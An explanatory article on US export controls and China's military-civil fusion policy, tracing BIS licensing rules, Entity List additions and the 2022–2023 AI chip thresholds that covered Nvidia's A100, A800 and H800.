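# US export controls and China's military-civil fusion: from the Entity List to AI chips

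## How US export licensing works and what military-civil fusion is

US export controls are federal rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may go abroad, and to whom. The State Department licenses weapons. The Commerce Department licenses "dual-use" items such as machine tools, lasers, aircraft engines and computer chips, which have both civilian and military applications. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and issues or refuses the licenses.

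Military-civil fusion is China's policy of removing barriers between its civil economy and its defense sector. Licensing dual-use goods depends on telling civilian customers from military ones, and in US officials' view, fusion blurs that distinction. Since April 2020, BIS has cited the policy as a reason to restrict sales to Chinese buyers, first in rules about military customers and later in countrywide controls on advanced chips.

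The legal authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its predecessor, a 1979 statute, lapsed in 2001, and presidents then kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency and using emergency economic powers. The 2018 Act has no expiration date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), and Congress used it to order a review of license requirements for countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, including China. The Act also covers "in-country transfers", which *Chapter 58* of title 50 of the US Code defines as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. A machine sold to a civilian factory in Shanghai can therefore need a new license before it is transferred to another user in the same city.

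### How a license requirement arises

An exporter first looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, which BIS maintains. Each entry has a classification number, such as 3A292. The first digit gives one of ten categories (3 is electronics), the letter separates equipment from materials, software and technology, and the remaining digits identify the entry. Most ordinary goods are not on the list and usually need no license. For each listed item, BIS gives reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and the exporter checks whether those reasons require a license for the destination, so an item that needs a license for China may not need one for Canada.

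Besides the list, license requirements also depend on the end user and the end use. BIS names foreign parties on its Entity List, and exporting specified items to them requires a license even if the same items could go to others in that country without one. The intended use can also change whether a sale requires a license, even when the product is the same.

Suppose an American manufacturer sells a fast digital oscilloscope, an instrument that displays electrical signals as curves on a screen, to an electronics company in Chengdu in 2008. The model captures more than 2.5 billion samples a second, which puts it under entry 3A292. That entry by itself triggers no license requirement for China, and the buyer is not on the Entity List, so if the company wants to test car radios, the manufacturer can ship the oscilloscope without a license. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions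 and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls for the People's Republic* (2007) lists 3A292 among the items that need a license once the exporter knows they are going to a military end use in China. If the buyer mentions in an email that the oscilloscope will check circuit boards on a missile production line, the manufacturer has to apply for a license, because under the rule "production" of a military item includes testing and quality assurance.

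The outcome of the application depends on the review policy. Officials review the oscilloscope application case by case, starting without a preferred answer. They refuse it if they find that the sale would make a material contribution to China's military capabilities and advance its military activities against US security interests. A different policy applies to items on the control list for national security reasons. In 2007 BIS set a general policy of approving these items for civil uses in China, but with a presumption of denial for any export that would make a "direct and significant contribution" to Chinese military capabilities. Under that presumption, the application fails unless the applicant makes a strong case. The presumption was still in force in March 2022, according to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022), a brief from the Congressional Research Service.

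The oscilloscope case depends on what the seller knows, and the regulations define knowledge broadly. It includes both certainty and, in wording the Commerce Department restated in 2004, "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will come about. Investigators may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of them, so a sales manager is not protected by telling the staff not to ask what the instrument is for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not", which would have covered exporters with a lower level of suspicion. The older phrase remained, and Compliance & Enforcement, a blog at New York University, later described high probability as an equal alternative to actual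 knowledge.

Exporters objected when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the standard to military end use. Those who sell through distributors complained that they often cannot tell where a product ends up, especially once it becomes part of another product. BIS answered that companies already had to screen for forbidden uses under other parts of the regulations, and that the commenters had supplied no evidence of high extra costs. The reply is reasonable on costs, but it does not help exporters identify their distributors' customers.

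### End-use checks and China's consent

The government can also check on buyers and goods in person, rather than relying only on what the seller knows. A BIS proposed rule in the Federal Register (2006) describes two kinds of end-use visit: pre-license checks, which test whether a prospective buyer is genuine, and post-shipment verifications, which check on the goods after export. *Export Controls* (2008), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the post-shipment visits. Commerce special agents or other US officials go to the importer or end user and inspect the item or the records of what became of it. They confirm that it is at the stated facility and that the owner is using it for the purpose on the license. Under their guidelines, they should also write down evasive answers.

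US agents cannot enter a factory in China on their own authority, so each visit needs the cooperation of the Chinese government, in practice the Ministry of Commerce. Checks there began after President Clinton's June 1998 summit in Beijing and mostly covered high-performance computers. When the Commerce Department announced the hundredth check, it praised the cooperation between the two countries. Later officials were more critical of the period. USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004) reports that the Chinese side had frustrated US teams for years.

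In April 2004, China's vice minister of commerce and Kenneth Juster, the US under secretary in charge of BIS, exchanged letters setting out an "end-use visit understanding". The text of the understanding is classified, but *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), the official summary of that month's trade talks, describes its procedures for visits and a mechanism for consultation when problems come up. GAO reported that the understanding raised the number of checks China would allow, and Juster told reporters in October 2004 that visits had become more routine.

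China requires an End-User Statement, a document from its Ministry of Commerce about the buyer, before it will accept a visit from US inspectors. In 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore required exporters to obtain one for most licensed sales to China worth more than $50,000, and the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* still lists the statement as a requirement for certain licensed sales. In October 2007, the ministry announced that Chinese entities could not host foreign governments for interviews or investigations about export controls without its permission, even if they were willing. US officials were still raising the issue of access in August 2023, when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said they had told their Chinese counterparts how they expected checks "to happen and to be enabled" (Export Compliance Daily, 2023).

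### What fusion means in Beijing and in Washington

*Unpacking Expanding Export Controls and Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2020 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traces the idea to a 1978 slogan of Deng Xiaoping's: join the military and the civil, join peace and war, put military products first, and let the civil side support the military. In the 1980s this mostly meant converting arms factories to make consumer goods. Little civilian technology reached the military, though shipbuilding and aerospace saw some benefit. The term "military-civil fusion" (*junmin ronghe*) appeared in the late 1990s and gradually replaced "civil-military integration", which BIS still used in its April 2020 rules.

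Under Xi Jinping, military-civil fusion became part of national strategy in 2014, and in January 2017 the leadership set up a Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development, headed by Xi. The policy's stated aim is a world-class military. It pursues this largely through domestic measures, by opening defense contracts to private companies and getting universities, research institutes and arms makers to share technology. State-owned defense groups had long held a monopoly, which brought corruption, outdated pricing and little innovation. Chinese researchers have studied the Pentagon's arrangements with commercial technology firms as a model. The analysts Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai see the program as an attempt to overcome weaknesses rather than a sign of strength.

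American officials, by contrast, emphasize how China obtains technology from abroad. A presidential proclamation of May 2020, which barred certain Chinese students and researchers from the United States, described fusion as a means to "acquire and divert foreign technologies". The Chinese program is mainly about who may develop and supply technology at home. The two are compatible, since an army that buys more from commercial firms also gets closer to whatever those firms have imported. But it is an inference that the program therefore diverts foreign technology to the army, and that inference needs its own evidence.

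The boldest version of the inference is that Chinese companies have no choice. CSIS says fusion policy gives the government authority to force companies in China to transfer products to the People's Liberation Army without the exporting country's consent, but it names no law. The two statutes usually cited in this argument are the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, which allows the state to requisition civilian resources once it has ordered a mobilization. These powers are serious, but on their face neither law gives the army a general peacetime right to a company's imported equipment, and both exist independently of fusion policy.

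The cases that CSIS mentions are not evidence of compulsion either. It cites a 2019 Defense Department report to Congress on technologies that China had sought since 2015, including radiation-hardened circuits, gyroscopes and anti-submarine equipment. It adds that some aviation and naval technology had gone legally to commercial customers who then passed it illegally to the military. Export controls exist to prevent this kind of diversion, but the customers may have sold the goods on for money, or out of patriotism, or because a firm that depends on official goodwill does not like to refuse. The last explanation is plausible, but it is a claim about political pressure, which a list of statutes can neither prove nor refute.

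Exporters can reduce diversion by dishonest buyers through careful screening. But a buyer's clean record and sincere promise give much less assurance if the state can take the goods anyway.

### The 2007 rule on military end use

US worry about civilian goods reaching the Chinese military predates military-civil fusion. The rule behind the oscilloscope example took effect on June 19, 2007, and BIS presented it as a trade-off. It created the military end-use control, limited to China and some 20 product areas, but also the "validated end-user" program, which let Chinese companies with a clean civilian record receive certain controlled items without individual licenses. The Commerce Department (2007) expected electronics, chemicals and semiconductor equipment to benefit.

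The control was narrow. BIS first proposed to cover 47 entries on the control list. After exporters objected, it weighed each item's military usefulness against its availability from other suppliers, especially within China, and cut the number to 31. It estimated that the new requirement would apply to about $5 million worth of goods a year. By comparison, US high-tech exports to China totaled $17.7 billion in 2006, according to *Securing our Exports to China* (Mancuso 2007), an op-ed by the under secretary who then ran BIS.

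In the op-ed, Mancuso argued from China's secrecy, pointing to its "rapid and opaque military modernization" and its test of an anti-satellite weapon that January. In the rule's background section, BIS instead cited a longstanding policy against exports that would add directly and significantly to China's military capability. It also cited a 2003 statement by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, in which members agreed to control unlisted dual-use goods headed for military use in countries under an arms embargo. Some European members had already said they would not apply the agreement to China.

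Neither the op-ed nor the background section mentions a Chinese policy of merging the civil and military economies. Mancuso came close when he said that military procurement increasingly relied on commercial products and that dual-use goods must not become a way around the arms embargo. But he described this as a general trend in how armies buy, and he concluded from it that trusted civilian customers should get easier access, the opposite of what BIS later concluded from military-civil fusion.

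Validated end users had to accept on-site reviews by US officials, but by September 2008 the United States and China had not agreed on terms for those reviews. China asked Commerce to approve no more companies until the two governments reached an agreement. GAO recommended suspending the validated end-user program in China. Commerce refused, arguing that the 2004 understanding already covered such visits.

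In 2007, exporters also asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to publish a list of Chinese military end users, so that the government would be responsible for identifying them. BIS declined because the control depended on how a buyer would use an item, "not necessarily by whom it will be used". It abandoned that position in 2020.

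## Naming military buyers: the 2020 rules and the Entity List

On April 28, 2020, BIS published two final rules meant to keep American goods from military buyers in China and several other countries. One ended a license exception for civilian customers, and the other extended the 2007 China rule to military customers. Both took effect on June 29. In both, BIS referred to military-civil fusion by its older name, civil-military integration. BIS skipped the proposal and public comment that had preceded the 2007 rule, as the 2018 Act permits, so exporters could not dispute its reasoning beforehand.

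### The end of the civil exception

License Exception CIV, short for "civil end users", had let exporters ship certain items controlled for national security reasons without a BIS license. The buyer and the use both had to be civilian, and the destination had to be in Country Group D:1, a set of countries of national security concern that includes China and Russia. Exporters decided for themselves whether a sale qualified. Once the rule removed the exception, these sales needed a license, and officials reviewed applications under the policy that already applied to such items.

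In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Elimination of License Exception Civil End Users (CIV)* (2020), the reason for the change is the growing integration of civilian and military technology development in these countries. BIS conceded that many governments align the two for the sake of efficiency, innovation and growth. The trouble, in its account, is that integration makes it harder for companies to know whether an item is going to a military user. BIS cited three kinds of evidence:

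- its own evaluation of export data on the customers then using the exception;
- the published strategies of D:1 countries, which it said were pursuing civil-military integration "to obscure U.S. exporters from easily determining" where an item would end up;
- US enforcement actions in which supposedly civil buyers had diverted American goods to military users.

The enforcement actions matter most, because they concern real diversion by the class of buyer that the exception covered. But BIS gave no number and named no case, so it is unclear how common such diversion was. BIS also did not report what the export data showed. It said that foreign governments' strategies were meant to conceal, but it quoted none of those governments, and the rule never names China. China's program of opening defense contracts to private firms may well confuse foreign sellers, but that does not mean it was designed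 to.

BIS argued only that exporters struggle to tell civil buyers from military ones, not that Chinese companies must hand over what they import. The remedy assumes that officials can make this distinction when a sales department cannot, which is plausible because the government has intelligence and enforcement records that companies lack. BIS expected little extra paperwork for physical goods, partly because a license typically lasts four years. It had no data on technology that companies share by email or in conversation, because exporters did not have to report those transfers.

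### From military uses to military users

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020) made the military controls for China cover both uses and users, as those for Russia and Venezuela had since 2014. A "military end user" is a country's armed services, national guard, national police, or government intelligence or reconnaissance bodies. The term also includes anyone else whose work is meant to support military end uses, including commercial suppliers.

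BIS also widened the definition of "military end use". The old definition relied on the regulations' term "use", which combined operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. The new one covers any item that "supports or contributes to" just one of those six activities, or to developing or producing a military item. It therefore includes an instrument that only helps to repair a military radar.

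The rule added 17 classifications to the items it covers, in fields from materials processing and electronics to sensors and propulsion. Several are broad entries for ordinary goods, such as general-purpose electronic equipment that falls below the stricter controls. In 2007 BIS cut its proposed list after weighing whether China could buy the same items elsewhere, but it published no such assessment in 2020.

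Finally, a presumption of denial replaced case-by-case review. BIS said it had been receiving only two or three applications a year under these controls for all three countries, and it supposed that exporters did not apply because they expected a refusal. The control therefore works mainly by discouraging sales before anyone applies, and those lost sales leave no record for judging its costs or benefits. BIS did gain more data on the sales that went ahead, because exporters now had to report nearly every shipment to China of an item on the control list, including many worth less than $2,500 that they could previously leave out.

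BIS refers only briefly to military-civil fusion in the text, writing that companies would need to examine Chinese buyers more carefully, "particularly in view of China's widespread civil-military integration". The rest of the justification comes from the 2017 National Security Strategy, which describes military competition with China and Russia.

### A chip tester for a factory with two product lines

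A hypothetical sale shows how the new rule works. A factory in Wuxi orders a machine from an American company to test chips for faults. The machine falls under entry 3B992, one of the 17 additions, which covers electronic-component inspection and testing equipment that the stricter entry 3B002 leaves out. Most of the factory makes control chips for washing machines, but one workshop makes circuits designed for missiles. The tester is for the washing-machine line. The seller knows about the missile workshop but has good reason to believe the tester will stay on the washing-machine line.

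The 2007 rule would not have required a license for this sale, because it depended on the item's use, which here is civil. Under the 2020 rule, the seller needs a license because the factory produces military items, which makes it a military end user. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), a guide for exporters first issued on the day the rule took effect, explains that any item the rule covers needs a license if the buyer is a military end user, even for a civil purpose.

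The factory's missile work counts even if it brings in only 2 percent of revenue, because BIS wrote that there is "no specific volume level" for military work. BIS gave no reason, but an obvious one is that workers could move a tester to missile production however small that business is. The tester would then also be in military end use, because BIS counts test equipment among the things that directly facilitate military production.

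The application then faces a presumption of denial, which BIS says an applicant can overcome by demonstrating "exclusive civil end use, consistent with U.S. national security interests". BIS gives the example of an American company with a supplier in China, and says the company should document what it sends to the supplier and what it receives in return. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *New Commerce Department FAQs Require Due Diligence by Exporters* that the goods in this example return to the United States. The tester company buys nothing from the factory, so it would need other proof, perhaps production records and a commitment to admit inspectors. A tester runs for years, so evidence of exclusive civil use is partly a forecast, which officials can confirm only by visiting the factory.

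### Which Chinese buyers count as military

If the factory made only washing-machine chips, the exporter would not need a license under the military end-user rule. BIS told exporters that a buyer engaged "exclusively in civilian work" is not a military end user. An exporter selling to a state-owned company must find out what the company does. If the buyer's parent does military work, the exporter must ask whether that work is relevant to the buyer's own activities. A university department doing civil research does not automatically count as military because another department works for the army, but the exporter must take that work into account. Exporters must investigate even a military hospital, including which patients it treats.

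Similarly, a distributor that sells laptops and phones to anyone, including soldiers, is normally not the end user of those goods. But the exporter needs a license if it knows that the distributor intends to pass the items on for a military end use.

These answers leave many cases unclear. WilmerHale pointed to a "vast range of activity" that is not exclusively civilian but not clearly intended to support military uses. For example, a chipmaker's standard parts may sometimes turn up in army equipment. The firm expected that cautious exporters, with no minimum share to rely on, might treat doubtful customers as military. BIS offers advisory opinions on particular buyers, which helps a company with one large customer more than a company with thousands.

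Still, the guidance is hard to reconcile with the strongest claim about fusion, that every Chinese company must surrender its imports to the army on demand. If that were true, there would be little point in asking what a company makes or which department will use an instrument. BIS told exporters to ask both questions, and its answers never mention fusion. It dealt with diversion separately, by keeping a power to notify exporters that particular sales need a license because of an "unacceptable risk" that the goods will reach a military user. BIS may have avoided treating all Chinese buyers as military because doing so would have disrupted a great deal of ordinary trade, though it did not make that argument.

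### Stated grounds on the Entity List

The military end-user rule leaves exporters to work out which buyers are military, whereas the government names the parties on the Entity List. A committee chaired by Commerce, with members from State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury, adds parties by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. To add a party, it needs reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. For the Chinese groups below, the license requirement covers everything subject to the regulations, including everyday goods not on the control list.

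The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives a reason for each addition, so the rules show how much of the list depends on fusion. The early supercomputing entries do not depend on it. In February 2015 the committee listed the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military, and the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The university had used American processors and boards to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers. BIS's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List; and Removal of Person* (2015) gives the reason for the listings: these computers "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". At first, officials reviewed license applications for the four bodies case by case.

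The United States added five more supercomputing bodies to the Entity List in June 2019, this time with a presumption of denial for license applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) gives unusually concrete reasons. Sugon, a computer maker, had publicly acknowledged various military uses and users of its machines. A People's Liberation Army (PLA) institute owned the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. The other three were chip companies in which Sugon held a stake, directly or through a subsidiary.

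According to the same rule, the defense university had kept buying under another name, using four unlisted addresses. This is good evidence that a listed buyer can get around a listing, but weak evidence about fusion, because the buyer was itself a military institution and did not have to compel a civilian firm to help.

In April 2021 the committee added seven more entities, including four national supercomputing centers and the chip designer Phytium. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) is much vaguer about these. It attributes activities supporting China's military actors, its military modernization "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction programs to the seven as a group, without specifying which body did what. In October 2022 BIS put extra limits on 28 entities already on the list, some of them supercomputing centers.

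The first large group of AI companies was added to the Entity List on human rights grounds. In October 2019 the committee listed 28 Chinese bodies: 20 police organizations in Xinjiang and eight companies, including the facial-recognition developers SenseTime and Megvii, the speech-recognition company iFlytek and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. In *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tied them to repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It made no military allegation, so the listings are not proof that Chinese AI companies serve the army. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, in *US Government Adds 28 Chinese Entities Associated with Human Rights Violations*, this was apparently the first time BIS had used the list against companies for abuses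 that did not otherwise involve goods under its rules.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List, Revision of Certain Entries* (2020) added 24 parties in June 2020 for military reasons, but the strength of the grounds varied widely. Ten belonged to, or had direct ties with, the complex that develops China's nuclear weapons. The Harbin Institute of Technology had sought American technology for missile programs. But for six entries covering the software company Qihoo 360, the robotics company CloudMinds and a research institute, the End-User Review Committee found only a "significant risk of becoming involved" in buying goods for military use, and the bureau published no facts to support that finding.

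Predicting that a commercial company will buy for the army comes close to the logic of military-civil fusion. *Commerce Department Adds Another 33 Chinese Entities and Research Institutions*, by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes the listings as part of a US effort against practices related to fusion. BIS did not mention fusion in the rule.

In December 2020, the committee listed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and ten related companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List, Revision of Entry* (2020) gives two reasons: China's doctrine of military-civil fusion, and evidence of dealings between SMIC and "entities of concern" in the country's arms industry. The bureau did not publish the evidence, but it evidently did not consider the doctrine sufficient on its own.

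SMIC also got milder treatment than most of the other 66 parties in that rule. Equipment needed only for the most advanced chips, those at 10 nanometers and below, faced a presumption of denial, while officials would consider everything else case by case. SMIC, listed because of fusion, could therefore still hope to buy older chipmaking tools. Twenty-five institutes of a state shipbuilding group had a more direct military connection, having been listed for acquiring or trying to acquire American goods for PLA programs, and they faced a presumption of denial on all items. This difference makes sense if fusion is a reason for caution about the most valuable technology, but little sense if fusion means that any tool sold to SMIC effectively goes to the army.

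### The lists since 2020

Also in December 2020, BIS published the Military End-User List, the kind of list it had refused to give exporters in 2007. The first version named about a hundred Chinese and Russian organizations. The license requirement for a listed company covers only the items in the military end-user rule, so a listing is less restrictive than most Entity List entries. The list is also deliberately incomplete. An exporter whose customer is not on it must still find out whether that customer does military work, so sellers still have to judge harder cases such as the Wuxi factory themselves. BIS added one entry and removed a duplicate in January 2021, according to Visual Compliance's *Addition of Entity to the Entity List* (2021).

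On December 2, 2024, BIS again cited military-civil fusion as a reason for listing companies, this time on a larger scale. It added 140 entries to the Entity List, most of them connected with China's chip industry. In its summary of the rule, BIS said that the companies were involved in advanced chips or chipmaking equipment "and/or" had supported China's Military-Civil Fusion Development Strategy, wording that does not show how many had supported the strategy. BIS also quoted an assistant secretary, Thea Rozman Kendler, who said the strategy created a significant risk that advanced chips would end up in military applications. The concern here is what China could do with chips it learns to make for itself, rather than a civilian buyer secretly passing on an import. The rule also removed three companies from the validated end-user program of 2007.

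In January 2025 BIS listed Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of large language models, together with its subsidiaries. BIS said that they advanced China's military modernization by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu said that the decision had no factual basis. Five years earlier BIS had listed the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii for their part in surveillance, but in Zhipu's case it treated AI research itself as a military contribution.

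In July 2024, BIS proposed revising the military end-user rule to separate armed forces from the companies that support them, which it would call "military-support end users". Sales to the armed forces would need a license for every item under the regulations, and sales to supporting companies would need one for anything on the Commerce Control List. For the Wuxi factory, this would have extended the license requirement from a selected set of items to the whole control list. Whether the factory was covered would still have depended on its own activities. BIS took comments until September 2024 but had issued no final rule when the administration changed in January 2025.

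Until 2025, an Entity List entry did not automatically cover a listed company's legally separate subsidiaries, although BIS told exporters to treat such ownership as a warning sign. If a listed institute owned 60 percent of a trading company in Ningbo, for example, the trading company could buy many goods without a license. On September 30, 2025, BIS published an interim final rule, known as the Affiliates Rule, that applied the parent's license requirements to any company at least 50 percent owned by one or more parties on the Entity List or the Military End-User List. The rule closed an obvious route for evasion, but it does little about military-civil fusion, which works largely through contracts and shared research between organizations that may own no part of each other.

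The rule was in force for about six weeks. After trade talks with Beijing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, and the agency's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension through January 10, 2027. BIS gave no reason for the extension, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked it to the trade truce. On the day the extension took effect, China's commerce ministry announced that it would suspend its own export controls on 16 American entities for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The ministry attributed its decision to the latest round of trade consultations.

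In December 2026, the trading company in Ningbo is again exempt from its parent's license requirements unless BIS lists it by name. Washington was willing to accept the risk of evasion for the sake of the truce, so its suspension of the Affiliates Rule is not evidence that the risk was imaginary. BIS has said it will consider the public comments on the rule in future rulemaking.

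## Controlling chips for the whole country, 2022 to 2026

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to get a license before selling its fastest processors to China or Russia. The reason was the same as for the military end-user rule. Nvidia said the order was meant to address the risk that the chips "may be used in, or diverted to" a military end use or end user, according to ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*. Fortune (2023) reported that the company had expected $400 million in quarterly sales to China.

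On October 7, 2022, BIS went much further and restricted such chips for every buyer in China. Selling them to a hospital to train software for reading X-rays now required the same license as selling them to a missile institute, with a presumption of denial in both cases. Exporters no longer had to work out whether a buyer had military ties.

### The parts of the October 2022 rule

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added three main entries to the control list. Entry 3A090 covers fast chips, 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them, and 3B090 covers certain machines for making advanced chips. Exporting any of these items to China requires a license, whatever the buyer intends to do with them.

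BIS also added controls on two end uses in China, and these still depend on what the seller knows. The first is work on supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations a second) at double precision, or 200 at single precision, in 41,600 cubic feet or less. The second is making chips at a factory that produces advanced processors or memory. A seller who knows that an item will be used to make chips at such a factory needs a license even if the item is too ordinary to be on the control list.

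Sellers can probably answer these questions more easily than the one in the 2020 rules. They can often find out what generation of chips a factory makes, but it is much harder to find out whether some of those chips end up in a radar.

Many of the products that BIS wanted to stop never pass through the United States, so it relied on a foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology. Suppose a British company designs an AI chip and a factory in Taiwan makes it. The chip is subject to US regulations if it is the direct product of specified American software or technology, or if the factory or one of its major components is itself a product of such technology. In either case, the British company needs a license from Washington to ship the chip to Shanghai.

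BIS wrote two new rules of this kind and expanded a third:

- The advanced computing rule covers foreign-made chips and computers that reach the performance limits, if the seller knows they are going to China.
- The supercomputer rule covers a wider range of foreign-made items, if the seller knows they are for a supercomputer in China.
- The Entity List rule covers foreign-made items when the seller knows that one of 28 listed Chinese bodies is a party to the sale, or will buy or make something that contains them.

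Suppliers already needed a license to provide the 28 bodies with anything subject to the regulations. The change extended the regulations to many more foreign products when these bodies were involved. BIS explained that ordinary controls would do little because many supercomputer parts based on American technology are made outside the United States. This argument is about supply chains and would apply equally if China had no fusion policy.

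The 28 entities include supercomputing centers, but also SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Dahua, whose presence fits the rule's aim of curbing surveillance better than its aim of curbing weapons development.

The last part of the rule restricts "US persons", a term that covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies. Suppose an American engineer works for a Japanese toolmaker and services one of its machines at a memory-chip factory in Wuhan. If the machine contains no American technology, the regulations do not cover it, but they still cover the engineer. Before October 2022, he generally needed a license only if he knew the work would contribute to a forbidden use, such as missiles or nuclear weapons. Under the new rule, he needs one if the work helps the factory make chips that exceed set technical limits, whatever their purpose.

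### How much of the rule rests on fusion

BIS names military-civil fusion twice. In the opening background section, it writes that China has mobilized vast resources for defense modernization, "including the implementation of its military-civil fusion development strategy". BIS mentions fusion there as part of describing China's military ambitions and does not base any particular control on it.

The other mention matters more because it supports the limits on US persons. BIS writes that fusion "makes it more difficult to tell which items are made for restricted end uses". A control that depends on what a US person knows about the end use therefore covers fewer cases than it used to, so BIS requires a license even when that person cannot determine the end use. BIS used much the same reasoning in April 2020, when it ended the license exception for civilian customers.

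BIS also describes the policy once without naming it, in a passage on chipmaking equipment, but it mostly justifies the controls on other grounds. It says that China is using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions, and to run autonomous systems for radar and jamming. It cites a US intelligence assessment from April 2021 that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. It also says that China uses AI to track its citizens without regard for human rights. None of these claims depends on fusion, since a weapons laboratory that simulates nuclear explosions, for example, is a military user under any definition.

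But these grounds alone do not explain why the hospital in Chengdu should need a license. If BIS could reliably keep chips away from weapons laboratories and police, it could have let other buyers have them. Fusion offers one explanation, since a civilian buyer might pass chips or computing time to the army without the seller finding out. BIS comes close to this argument when it defends a separate license requirement for chip-design technology that Chinese companies send abroad for manufacture, citing a "historical precedent" of Chinese-designed chips being diverted to military modernization. It gives no example in that passage, though elsewhere it singles out the chip designer Phytium among the listed bodies.

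Another explanation is that BIS wanted to hold back China's computing as a whole. BIS says it intends to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips, or to further develop AI and supercomputing, for uses contrary to US interests. It adds that China's ability to make such chips at home would itself be contrary to those interests. A particular buyer's honesty hardly matters for that purpose.

BIS expected about 1,700 extra license applications a year, of which 1,600 would come from the new chip and computer entries and only five from the limits on US persons, the one part it explicitly defends by reference to fusion. These counts are a poor measure of effect, because an engineer who stops traveling to Wuhan files no application. If BIS had deleted both mentions of fusion, the controls on chips and supercomputers would have kept nearly all their stated justification, but the limits on US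 persons would have lost their main argument.

The exceptions also fit badly with the idea that anything in China is within the army's reach. BIS promised case-by-case review for chipmaking items going to factories in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries. Officials would consider the level of technology, the factory's customers and its plans for complying with the rules. To avoid disrupting supply chains, BIS also let companies that were not from China or another country of concern keep assembling and testing controlled chips in China until April 2023, provided the finished chips went to customers elsewhere. BIS evidently thought that ownership and supervision could reduce the risk, at least for a while.

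### The A100, the A800 and the 4,800 limit

Under entry 3A090, a chip needed a license for China only if it reached both of two thresholds. The first was a computing speed of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation. BIS later called this measure total processing performance (TPP). The second was a rate of data exchange with other chips of 600 gigabytes a second.

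Nvidia's specifications for the A100, a chip widely used to train AI models, list 624 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 312 trillion at 16 bits. Multiplying either speed, in trillions, by its number of bits gives 4,992. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but BIS told exporters to use the ordinary figure. The A100 therefore exceeded the limit on processing performance, and its link to other chips, at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly matched the limit on transfer speed.

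Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with its link slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. It calculated just as fast but fell below the second limit. The entry also covers chips that are "programmable" to reach the limit, because BIS had anticipated that a buyer might undo such a change. Nvidia said in a statement to Reuters, carried by The Express Tribune, that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit. Nvidia later slowed the link on its newer H100 as well and sold that version in China as the H800.

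The slower link was a handicap for training large AI models, because developers train them on thousands of chips at once and the chips must constantly exchange results. An analyst at CCS Insight called the change a significant downgrade for data centers of that size. But customers lost little if they needed fewer chips or could arrange the work so that the chips communicated less.

In October 2023, BIS removed the link speed from the test. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a license for China, which covered the A800 and H800. BIS also added a measure called performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimeters. A data-center chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 came under the strictest control if its density was at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could have replaced one large chip with several small ones.

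A numerical limit caps how powerful a chip any Chinese buyer may have without a license, but it does not limit how many chips a buyer may have or separate military computing from civilian computing. Exporters could sell chips just under the limits to most Chinese companies without any inquiry into military-civil fusion, although the military end-user rule and the Entity List still applied. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed license applications for some faster chips, including Nvidia's H200, more leniently.

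### From the chip's destination to the buyer's headquarters

The 2023 revision also dealt with Chinese companies outside China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced a license requirement based on where the buyer is headquartered. A Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Frankfurt needs a license for controlled chips even though an independent German company in the same city does not. The requirement took effect on November 17, 2023, and applies to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the group of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

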